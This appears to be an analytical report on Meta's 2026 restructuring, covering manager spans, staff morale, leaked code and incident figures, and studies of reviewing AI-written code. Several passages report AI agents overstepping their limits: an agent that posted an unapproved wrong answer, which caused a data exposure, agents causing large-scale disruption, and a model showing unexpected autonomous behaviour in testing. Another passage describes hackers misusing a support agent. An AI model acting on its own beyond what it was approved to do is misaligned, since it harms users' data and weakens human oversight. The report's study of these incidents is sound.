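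Extra managers would make it easier to meet regularly with each employee. For a manager with 50 people, meeting each of them for half an hour a week takes more than 60% of a 40-hour week, not counting time to prepare, read work, hire or talk to other teams. With 20 people, the meetings take a quarter of the week. A manager of 50 who can spare only ten hours a week for meetings has 12 minutes for each person.

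Managers don't have to hold weekly meetings. Zuckerberg has said that he holds no regular one-to-ones with his direct reports, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, works similarly with about 60 direct reports, according to Fortune (2025). But the people who report directly to a chief executive are mostly experienced executives who run large organizations. Zuckerberg said that anyone reporting to him must be able to manage themselves, and that for the rest of the company management was an important way for people to grow. That second group includes the engineers Meta had just drafted into unfamiliar work.

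Performance ratings are harder to skip than meetings. A manager with 50 reports has two and a half times as many reviews to write as a manager with 20. If a careful review takes three hours, which is only a guess, 50 reviews take nearly four working weeks and 20 take a week and a half.

The September request may have been Meta's way of keeping the June promise, but this is an inference. Business Insider's sources are not known to have connected the two.

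The estimate of 195 could also be too high or too low. Since 50 was a maximum, managers may have averaged fewer reports in June. If they averaged 30, the division already had about 217 managers and needed only 108 more. The new limit of 20 is also a maximum, and if teams settled at an average of 15 reports, the division would need 434 managers, which is 304 more than at 50:1.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people were still in Applied AI by September. If the division had shrunk to 5,000 people and the number of managers had fallen in proportion, Meta would have needed 150 extra managers to meet the 20:1 limit, instead of 195. If the division had started with 130 managers and kept them all, they would have been enough only once it had shrunk to 2,600 people. A 60% drop in three months seems unlikely, so Meta probably did need more managers to keep its promise, though perhaps well below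 195.

Resignations are another possible explanation. In August Gergely Orosz wrote of a "resignation-wave" at Meta, which he blamed on the layoffs and on the reassignment of 20 to 30% of software engineers with almost no notice. If many managers were among those who left, Meta would have needed to replace them even without the new limit. Both explanations could be true, and there is no public information on how many managers resigned.

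### Why the causes are hard to separate

TechSpot reports that favorable sentiment fell from 74% to 55% in the half-year Pulse survey, which measures how Meta's employees feel. This is better evidence than the interviews because it doesn't depend on who chose to talk to a journalist. The fall also fits what Bosworth and Cox were telling staff.

However, the published figures cover the whole company and cannot show which change made people unhappy. They do help estimate how much of the fall could have come from Applied AI. Excluding the people being laid off, Meta had about 67,500 employees in the middle of the year, roughly one in ten of them in Applied AI. If Applied AI's staff had been as favorable as everyone else before the transfers, answered the survey at the same rate, and then all become unfavorable, the company's score would have fallen by about seven points. The other 12 points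 would have to have come from elsewhere in Meta.

Dull work in Applied AI therefore cannot explain most of the fall. The draft could explain more of it, because it also hurt the teams that lost people. Orosz writes that some teams shrank by 30 to 40% and struggled with their workloads, and that he talked to teams whose most knowledgeable engineers had left to do AI labeling. Wide spans could also have contributed outside Applied AI, in the units that had adopted pods.

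Layoffs and staff tracking affected far more people. The remaining staff wondered whether they would be laid off next. Several employees hoped to be, IBTimes UK reports, because the package included 16 weeks of pay and 18 months of health cover. Twenty-six employees have since sued, claiming that Meta's AI systems targeted people on medical leave, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

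The tracking software recorded keystrokes and mouse clicks on US employees' devices to train AI agents. Politis, summarizing Reuters, writes that anger deepened after staff learned of the software, that many feared they were training their own replacements, and that some confronted Bosworth. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the software. The coverage doesn't mention a petition about managers.

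Meta's performance reviews also caused trouble. Engineers learned that reviews would take into account how many tokens they used, meaning the units of text that an AI model reads and writes. Some then used AI just to raise their counts, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Meta may have counted tokens partly because its managers had so many direct reports, since a manager who cannot follow the work of 50 people will be tempted to rely on a number. But Meta was pushing AI so hard that it might have counted tokens anyway.

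These changes came within a few months of each other, and so did Meta's attempts to fix them:

| Possible cause | Who it affected most | Meta's response by the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spans | Applied AI and units with village heads | Promised a limit of about 20 reports |
| Forced transfers | Draftees and the teams they left | Let draftees apply elsewhere, and let some return |
| Dull work | Applied AI | Promised to create other roles |
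| Layoffs | The whole company | Expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 |
| Tracking | US employees | Allowed short breaks from it, then paused it |

Meta also promised bigger budgets for team events, better-stocked office kitchens and assigned desks in many offices. If the next Pulse score rises, it will be just as hard to tell which of these measures helped.

The testimony establishes that many employees were unhappy, that leadership knew this by early June, and that at least one pod lead had responsibility without the usual training or tools. It also suggests that Meta thought wide spans were part of the problem, since it promised to reduce them. But Meta made that promise alongside kitchen improvements. Executives who wanted to calm people down had good reason to grant any request that was easy to meet, and adding managers for 3% of a division's headcount was easier than ending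 the draft.

My best guess from the numbers is that layoffs and tracking lowered the company-wide score the most, while forced transfers and dull work caused most of the harm inside Applied AI. Having so many employees report to each manager probably made both harder to bear.

Meta probably has the data to check this. Since 50 was a maximum, some managers in Applied AI must have had smaller teams, whose members had gone through the same draft and wrote the same kind of puzzles. If people who shared a manager with 15 others were much happier than people who shared one with 49, team size would be the likely reason. Meta has not published such a comparison.

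## Meta's internal figures on AI-written code and incidents

Meta hasn't published anything that compares managers who have small teams with managers who have large ones, but four of its internal figures on code and incidents have leaked. Reuters reported them in August 2026, and they are the best numerical evidence of how engineering at Meta changed as the company pushed its staff to use AI. Each is a change from the year before, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*:

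- Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%.
- Changes that reached users as new or better features rose 36%.
- Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%.
- The time staff spent dealing with incidents rose 70%.

Andrew Bosworth gave the first two figures in an internal post in early June. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the incident figures to other internal posts, but doesn't say who wrote them or when. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures, which is slight evidence that they are genuine, because it did push back on other parts of the Reuters investigation, such as the meaning of the 60% team cuts.

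None of the four figures measures AI-written code directly. The 220% figure includes all changes to the systems in question, human or AI, and the coverage doesn't give AI's share. AI is still the obvious explanation, since Meta certainly didn't triple its engineering staff. But the company was also asking engineers for at least one code change a week and counting their AI use in performance reviews, and an engineer can raise the count by splitting one change into three.

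### What the ratios show

The starting amounts in the table are invented to make the percentages easier to compare. Only the percentage changes in the first four rows come from Meta.

| | Year before | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 3,200 | +220% |
| Feature changes reaching users | 100 | 136 | +36% |
| Major incidents | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Staff hours spent on incidents | 1,000 | 1,700 | +70% |
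| Code changes per feature change | 10 | 23.5 | 2.35 times as many |
| Hours per incident | 100 | 121 | +21% |
| Incidents per 1,000 code changes | 10 | 4.4 | −56% |
| Incidents per 100 feature changes | 10 | 10.3 | +3% |

Most coverage took the figures to mean that AI agents had produced a large amount of code at Meta that did little for users and caused failures. The Next Web wrote that the agents were "producing volume rather than value." The increases in code changes per feature and hours per incident fit that reading.

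The fall in incidents per code change doesn't fit it nearly as well. If the new code changes had been as risky as the old ones, incidents would have risen by 220%, as code changes did, to 32 instead of 14. The average code change in 2026 seems to have been less than half as likely to cause a major incident as one before.

These figures may reveal little about the quality of AI's code. AI makes it easier to make small changes, such as one-line corrections to tests, which are unlikely to cause incidents. Meta's automated tests may also have improved. And some incidents appear long after the change that caused them, so this year's code may still cause more.

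Incidents per code change is the better guide to whether AI-written code is unusually dangerous, but the total number of incidents is more useful for judging how many people Meta needs to deal with them, because each one needs a response however many other changes went well. Incidents per feature hardly changed, so Meta was arguably about as reliable as before for the amount it shipped.

All these ratios assume that the figures cover the same systems and periods, and they may not. The 220% is for internal platforms and infrastructure, while the 36% is for what users received, which includes changes to the apps themselves. The incident figures may cover the whole company, and some security incidents have nothing to do with a code change. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan that would have laid off* limits the 220% to Meta's "AI software platforms," but this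 looks like a mistake, since TechSpot and Politis both write of internal platforms in general.

A rough check suggests that incidents per code change still fell, though the size of the fall is uncertain. Suppose internal platforms accounted for only half of Meta's code changes a year ago, and changes to everything else grew by just 36%. Total code changes would then have risen to 2.28 times what they were, and incidents per change would have fallen by 39% instead of 56%. The ratio would have stayed level only if internal platforms had made up about 2% of all changes a year ago, which is hard to believe.

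### Why 220% more code became 36% more features

Some of the extra code was never meant to become a feature. Engineers change internal platforms to make them faster, to replace old tools or to prepare for later products, and users may not notice these changes for a year, if ever. Some of the changes may also have fixed earlier ones.

Code review could be another cause. With 3.2 times as many changes, an engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 16 if each change still took as long to review. She could skim, let AI do some of the checking, or leave changes waiting. More reviewers would help, and a company gains some when it turns managers back into engineers.

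Faster coding helps only until a team runs out of good ideas for what to build. If a product team has ideas for ten good features a year but only enough engineers to build eight, faster coding lets it build two more. After that, it needs better product decisions, which may or may not come from its manager.

Cornelißen argues that the effort moved into review, verification and incident response, which a count of code changes doesn't measure. This is plausible, and researchers have found similar gaps between code and finished software outside Meta. But the leaked figures cover only the time spent on incidents. They don't show how long changes waited for review or how much time reviewers spent on them, so there is least data for the explanation that matters most for supervision.

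The 36% also looks poor mainly because it stands next to 220%. A third more features in a year would please most companies, as long as the features were about as substantial as before. It was disappointing because of how Meta had planned to use the gains. A team that loses 60% of its people has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to maintain its output. If the number of people building features had stayed about the same over the year, 36% more output would have allowed Meta to lose about 26% of them and still ship as much as it had a year earlier. That is close to the total cut that one human-resources executive had projected, but far from enough for the teams in the 60% scenarios. It also leaves out the extra time spent on incidents.

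### Fewer people to deal with incidents

Staff losses could explain some of the extra time spent on incidents. Gergely Orosz blames a series of outages on the May layoffs and on the transfers to AI training work, which took engineers from both infrastructure and product teams. Engineers who have just inherited a system may take much longer to find a fault in it than the engineers who built it.

On-call duty, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, is harder for small teams. Orosz puts the minimum for a healthy rotation at six engineers. With weekly shifts, each of the six would be on call about nine times a year. In a five-person pod with a designer and a product manager, each of the three engineers would be on call about 17 times, and more often when one is on holiday. Pods can share a rotation, and Meta's may have done so, but then engineers get alerts about systems they know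 less well.

How much the staff losses explain depends on which periods the 70% figure compares, which nobody has reported. Meta began drafting engineers into Applied AI in April and made the layoffs in late May. If the figure compares one full year with another and ends around June, the losses affected only the last few weeks of that year and cannot account for much. If it compares a single month, such as June, with the same month in 2025, they could account for a lot.

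In March, before most of the losses of experienced engineers, infrastructure teams first reported "reliability warning signs" and connected them to the growth in AI-generated code. So the trouble probably began with the code, and the losses may have made it slower to fix.

A people manager could also have made a real difference to on-call staffing. A manager with 50 reports might not learn that the same two engineers had been up every night until one of them resigned. A manager with eight would probably notice earlier and ask for more people, or tell the team to ship less for a month.

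### What went wrong between March and August

The infrastructure teams' warning in March was mainly about reviewing work. More code was arriving than the existing checks could comfortably handle, and the remedy would have been better tests, more reviewers or a slower pace. Line managers weren't needed to pass the warning up, because the engineers had already posted it where executives could read it. Responding to it required someone senior enough to slow down the use of AI, but Meta's leaders were pressing for more of it.

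By 2022, Meta had replaced much of its early recklessness with a principle of moving fast with stable infrastructure, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *4 most embarrassing ever outage*.

Also in March, an AI agent's bad advice exposed data inside the company. Meta had deployed the agent to help engineers analyze technical questions. Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* reports that the agent found a question on a forum and answered it on its own initiative. The answer was wrong, and an engineer who followed it changed settings that gave employees access to data they shouldn't have been able to see. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its security incident scale.

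Two accounts of the incident differ on who was at fault. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes AI acting without authorization and causing a major breach. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response," that the engineer knew the answer came from a bot, and that nobody had mishandled user data. The accounts are compatible because the agent posted something nobody had approved, and a person then acted on it without checking it properly.

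Agent oversight failed because the answer was posted without an engineer's approval, and work review failed because no second person checked the new settings before they took effect. In Clayton's account, the engineer was to blame, which is convenient for a company that was trying to persuade its own staff to use agents. A disclaimer is a weak safeguard when people see dozens of them a day. A people manager would almost certainly not have caught the mistake, since even one with a small team doesn't read every forum answer within two hours. Over months, though, a good manager might have taught the engineer to be more suspicious of such answers.

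The internal post about large-scale disruption by unchecked agents followed in April. The published excerpts don't describe what the agents did, but an agent's mistakes could easily outgrow a person's. For example, an engineer deleting old files by hand may notice after the fifth that something still uses them, while an agent with the same instruction and the same misunderstanding could delete 50,000 before anyone looks. The remedies are technical: narrow permissions, a cap on how much an agent can change at once, and an alarm that somebody responds to. The engineers who run the systems have to set these up, and managers can at most give them the time to do it.

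The failure the public noticed came in June, when hackers used Meta's new AI customer-support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. This agent was dealing with outsiders, some of whom were trying to misuse it. Meta needed to set tighter limits on what the tool could do to an account and have security testers attack it before the launch. Orosz counts the takeovers among the results of the layoffs and transfers. He may be right if the people who would have tested the tool had left or moved, but he doesn't show that they had. More managers in Applied AI would have made no difference, because nothing connects the tool to that division.

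Meta confirmed another problem in August, a day after launching a coding product called Muse Code: one of its models had shown unexpected autonomous behavior during internal security testing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, places this alongside similar admissions by the two rival companies. Security tests are partly meant to find such behavior, so the case is less damning than the headline's claim that Meta's agents had "gone rogue" suggests. It is still another reason for agent oversight, particularly for test environments that a model cannot escape.

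The missing supervision was not mainly people management in any of the five cases, which is evidence against reading the September request for managers as a response to these failures. But the sample is skewed toward incidents that reporters hear about, which have a log, a severity rating or a famous victim. If a team slowly gets worse because nobody coached its new engineers, there is no Sev 1, and the effect might appear only as a few extra hours on each incident.

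### Where agents saved time

Agents also did some jobs well in the same months. In April, Meta said agents had cut some investigations from about ten hours to about 30 minutes in its capacity-efficiency program, which looks for ways to run the company's services on less computing power.

That is 20 times as fast, though Meta chose the example and wrote "some" investigations. It also counts only the investigation itself. If an engineer then spent two hours checking the agent's findings, the total would be two and a half hours, which is four times as fast and still excellent.

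The work suits agents because an engineer can easily measure whether a proposed change saves computing power, and a wrong proposal does little harm if somebody rejects it. Incidents are harder because the engineer often doesn't know what kind of fault she is looking for, and users may stay locked out while she follows a wrong guess. Meta may therefore have saved hours on one kind of investigation even though its total time on incidents rose by 70%.

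In December 2026, Meta gave a more detailed account of this kind of work when it described ASEA, an agent that tunes the servers running its advertising models. ASEA hands tasks to more specialized agents, which draft changes, and engineers approve every one. Meta credits ASEA with contributing to about two-thirds of an efficiency target in its first four months. Rupture Brief Tech's *Meta Says Its ASEA Agent Contributed to About Two-Thirds of an Ads* (2026) notes that Meta did not reveal the target's size, how it divided the credit between the agent and the engineers, or how many proposals the engineers rejected.

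In one result, a team launched a new model for ranking ads that needed about twice as much computing per request as the old one. Two changes halved the capacity it required, so it ran on roughly the same amount of hardware as the old model. But Meta measured the halving against an untuned version of the new model. Engineers working without the agent would surely have done some tuning, so the reduction due to the agent itself was probably less than 50%.

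Meta now says validation is the bottleneck in this work. Agents can draft changes faster than engineers can confirm that the changes are safe, partly because engineers still run canary tests by hand, trying each change on a small part of the system before it goes everywhere. Meta plans to automate those tests next and does not mention adding managers. This is the clearest public evidence that one group at Meta could not review work as fast as it was produced, but it concerns only one team's servers.

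### Zuckerberg's July forecast

At the July town hall, Zuckerberg admitted that agents were developing more slowly than Meta had hoped, but he still expected them to bring more benefits within three to six months.

Zuckerberg also explained why Meta had been in such a hurry. He said that when executives began planning the restructuring in January and February, the company's "top people" worried that it would adapt too slowly, and executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The remarks come from a Reuters report that Marneedi (2026), a blogger and harsh critic of Meta, quotes at length in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*. That title goes too far, because Zuckerberg doesn't say in the quoted remarks whether the layoffs worked.

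Zuckerberg said that certain bets "haven't come to fruition yet." Engadget writes that he meant Meta's investment in AI agents, but in the Reuters passage he meant the company's bets on its new structure, with its small pods and few managers. The Reuters version is safer to rely on because Reuters is the original source. By that account, Zuckerberg was conceding that the reorganization had not yet paid off, and he linked this to the slow progress of the agents it depended on.

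His forecast covers early October 2026 to early January 2027, so by early December it had about a month left. It is vague enough that almost any improvement would fulfil it. He also had reason to be hopeful in public, because Meta planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, and analysts expected that to use up the company's cash from operations for the year.

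Meta has made some progress since then. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) reported in October that Meta's internal agents had become noticeably more efficient and accurate. The engineers had simplified the part of the system that decides which agent should handle a task, after finding that it worked worse when given too much information. ASEA's results also suggest progress, but Meta doesn't say which four months they cover, and they may predate the forecast.

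Both are engineers' accounts of their own successes in particular systems, so neither shows that Meta as a whole is turning more of its code into features. The company's financial results are a poor test of that too. Orosz notes that Meta was already reporting record revenue and profits in the months when its agents were disappointing Zuckerberg. Advertising sales can grow for many reasons unrelated to how its engineers work.

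Employees' impressions are no better as a test. Some apparently felt that AI was saving them a lot of time, since Bosworth told staff in August to stop using those savings as a reason to ask for time off. But if an engineer's code has to wait for somebody else, she can finish her own tasks in half the time while the company ships only a little more.

The Next Web argues that the matter would be settled by whether features ever catch up with code, a number it says Meta has "stopped publishing." Meta never published it; the 220% and the 36% both came from a leaked post. Repeating Bosworth's comparison for the last quarter of 2026 would be a fair test of the forecast, and would be more useful if it included how long changes wait for review. Without that, the evidence supports at most that agents got better at some narrow, easily measured jobs, roughly on Zuckerberg's schedule.

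## Studies of how people direct and check AI work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how long code changes waited for review and how carefully people read them, neither of which Meta's leaked figures show. The study was done at another, unnamed company that sells customer-support software to businesses and has several hundred people in research and development.

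In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed them a target of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, much like a diff at Meta, and merging it adds it to the company's code.

### A target of twice as many code changes

The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI coding tools and how heavily. In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, ten months after the email, the average was 44.3, so the company roughly met its target.

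It is harder to tell how much of this was due to AI. The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (a 50% rise) while those colleagues go from 20 to 24 (a 20% rise), the estimated effect of AI is a 25% gain, because 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25.

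By this method, a developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and was about 1.5 times its old level at the amount of use typical in April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time, and the data cannot show whether AI caused it.

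Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because almost everyone used AI by early 2026, which left few colleagues who didn't use it for comparison. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains that could more easily be due to chance.

The engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the doubling target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and each developer's output of new features and bug fixes more than doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers did not measure the quality of the features.

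The company was also close to a best case, since it didn't limit spending on commercial AI tools and had many new code repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Meta presumably has a lot of older code.

### How the company kept up with review

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

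The table applies the published percentages to an invented starting volume of 1,000 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved it without comment | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 110 | 990 | 9 times |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the period, while the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed limit on careful review, and the company handled the remaining pull requests by approving them quickly or letting software check them.

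A reviewer who reads a good change carefully may still approve it without comment. But after the target was announced, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This makes it less likely that reviewers were approving changes without comment because the code had become cleaner.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. Among changes that received written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because fewer changes received written comments.

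The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. But there were so many more changes that the number of reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, and each reversal takes somebody's time.

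The researchers had no data on service outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to change in two years. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers. A team could lose that knowledge over a year without reversing more changes than usual, and notice the loss only when the one person who understood a system resigned.

He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. According to a Dropbox leader quoted in a report by the software company DX, Dropbox has tried something similar, with agents that rate the risk of each change so that developers and reviewers can decide what to do with it. Someone senior has to set the rules, but one person can do so for hundreds of engineers, so this doesn't require more line managers.

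### Why much more code led to few extra releases

A merged change may still be far from software that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools.

The economists matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They did not use developers from the same year because many of those developers were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

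The table shows the increase from each generation of tools about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a small set of changes that a developer saves with a description, and a release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
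| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the best-known results: roughly 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Comparing commits with releases is slightly unfair, because only the commit total includes agents working on their own. These agents couldn't publish releases, so the economists counted their effect on releases as zero. If the agents freed developers to finish releases sooner, 30% is too low. Excluding these agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

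Releases rose 29% among users of Claude Code, but the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent were close to zero. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so the economists had to leave them out of this part of the analysis.

The percentages probably overstate what a company of full-time engineers would gain. They are averages of individual changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with agents working alongside them, and the most active quarter made 62% more. The data also cover only public projects, while most of Meta's code is private.

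The economists' explanation is that AI speeds up some stages of software production but leaves people with as much work as before at others. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at that stage. Neither can easily replace the other, which they express as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At a value of zero, plenty of code couldn't make up for a lack of human effort at all, while above 1 it largely could.

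With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of a stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the growth in incoming code, H is the growth in human effort, and θ is how much the stage depends on the code. Suppose it depends equally on both, so that θ is 0.5:

- If code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%.
- If code becomes unlimited and human effort stays the same, output rises by 26%.
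- If code triples and human effort doubles, output rises by about 130%.

Once there is a lot of code, adding more achieves almost nothing unless people can do more with it. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look for where people are spending too much time and see how AI can help there.

The economists calculated the elasticity from the same drop between commits and releases that it is meant to explain, so it is not separate evidence for the explanation. Some of the drop, at least in the number of lines, could also come from AI writing longer code. Human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as review. A release may be delayed because nobody has reviewed it, or equally because nobody has decided what should be in it. More reviewers would help only with the first kind of delay, while a good manager might help with the second.

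Demand may also be a limit. The economists looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen sharply in some of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

Better models could ease the bottleneck, though the two studies found different effects so far. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code gained much more after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the same release, but so few developers were still working without AI that the comparison is imprecise. Neither study measured whether code from a newer model takes less time to check, which matters most for review.

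### Data from 500 organizations, and the ideal team size

LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026) compares Meta's results with figures from more than 500 organizations. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering productivity, published the figures in its second-quarter 2026 report, Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*.

At the median organization, pull requests per engineer per week rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94. DX adjusts these numbers for the complexity of each change. The share of time that engineers spent on new features barely changed, from about 57% to 58%. Their confidence that they could change the code without breaking something fell by 6.1%, although they found the code easier to understand than before.

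The 37% rise depends heavily on the period measured. DX's *AI's impact on engineering velocity is more modest than expected* reports a rise of only 7.76% between November 2024 and February 2026. Much of the later growth came in the last two quarters, and the two reports may not cover the same customers.

Reock acknowledges that the data have no control group, because more than 90% of engineers now use AI. Something else may have caused the changes. All the organizations are DX customers, and DX has a commercial interest in persuading companies to measure more than the amount of code.

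Developers in the DX surveys were less happy with how quickly they got reviews, but this doesn't prove that reviews became slower. Rafe Colburn, an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, points out in the report that a delay was tolerable when writing the code took two days, but "feels unbearable" when it takes ten minutes. The delays that He and colleagues found are better evidence because they come from time records.

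LeadDev's key takeaways also include "right-sized teams are five to eight people." This is the opinion of Peter Bell, the founder of Gather.dev, who is writing a book about AI in engineering. It looks like a DX finding because it comes directly after the DX figures, but DX could not have tested it with these data, which it reports by company, not by team.

Bell gives two reasons for this team size. Several engineers working with agents can easily produce more changes at once than they can combine, so only one or two of them should work on the same repository. People also like to belong to a group of about the size Bell suggests. Both reasons are sensible, and the number is close to Gergely Orosz's minimum of six engineers for on-call duty, though that is also a rule of thumb. If Bell is right, Meta's pods of three to five were slightly too small. Bell's team size doesn't determine how many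 people one manager should have, since a manager with 20 reports could look after three such teams.

### How many agents one person can direct

An engineer who directs several agents faces the same bottleneck on a smaller scale. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the useful output of agents is the smaller of what the agents produce and what a person has time to review.

Suppose an agent works alone for 40 minutes and its result takes ten minutes to check. Each agent then needs ten minutes of attention in every 50, so one engineer can keep five agents busy. A sixth would only add to the work waiting to be checked. If she also needs five minutes before each check to remember the agent's task, the limit drops to between three and four.

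More capable agents can work alone for longer, which raises the number one person can supervise, but they may also return larger changes to check. If each agent works for two hours and each check takes 40 minutes, one person can supervise four agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change was 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

All this assumes that the engineer checks everything. She can direct 20 agents if she skims their work or doesn't look at it, and some field data suggest that people with many agents get less of their work reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of code changes without signs of AI, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onward. The rate for changes with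 signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific people rather than from AI code in general. The review rate was far lower for a group the paper calls "fleet operators," presumably developers who run many agents. Another person reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes.

These developers were already unusual in early 2024, when only about half of their changes had a review and the analysis found no signs of AI in any of the code. Perhaps they were senior people whom colleagues trusted, or they worked on projects with nobody else to review their code. But the later fall to under 30% is still large, and it happened while the rate for non-AI changes stayed level.

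The measure also counts a change as unreviewed when a developer carefully reads everything her own agents wrote and then merges it. This is arguably correct for code she wrote herself, but less so when an agent wrote it and she is the first person to read it. There is therefore probably less unchecked code than the review rate suggests.

This evidence shows what people do when they have many agents, but not how many agents they could direct well. To find that out, researchers would need to give similar engineers two, five or ten agents, plant known mistakes in the agents' work, and count how many mistakes each engineer misses.

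### Mistakes that experts still caught

If AI could check work as well as an expert, the shortage of human reviewers would matter much less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested how close recent models come to doing its employees' work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of a colleague.

In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February, AI had failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job.

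In November, Epoch published results for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

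In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Automatic tests would catch few of these faults. A draft that meets 82% of the grading criteria may look finished, and only someone who knows the subject will see that the main result is missing.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing human reviewers with AI, especially when the same model writes and checks the code. Code is easier to review than research because a reviewer can run it and see whether it works, although a test can't show that a feature wasn't worth building.

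Epoch's test is small, and the graders were judging work they normally do themselves, which may have made them strict. Its tasks are mostly research and communication, so the scores don't carry over directly to software. The general point probably applies to parts of Meta's Applied AI division, where somebody has to judge whether a problem written for a model is good.

### Managers in these studies

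The study by He and colleagues is the only one of these with separate results for managers, and it studies them as programmers. The 42 people in management roles produced about 86% more pull requests after they started using AI, compared with increases of 27% to 42% for most groups of engineers. The researchers think AI may be letting managers who had written little code contribute more. Many of these managers presumably started with few pull requests, which partly explains the high percentage.

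The study doesn't show how the managers made time for coding. An hour of coding a day takes five hours a week, half of what a manager with 20 reports would need for a weekly half-hour meeting with each of them. The managers may have saved that time by using AI for other tasks, worked longer, or spent less time with their staff. The same question applies to Meta, which has also told its managers to write code.

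An earlier working paper by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), found that programmers with an AI assistant did more coding and less project management. This is limited evidence that AI reduces the need for management, although it is sometimes taken that way, because organizing a project's tasks is different from coaching and rating people. The paper also predates the agents that produce most of the extra code today. A programmer running five agents may need more people to check the results, even if autocomplete alone would reduce the help they need from others.

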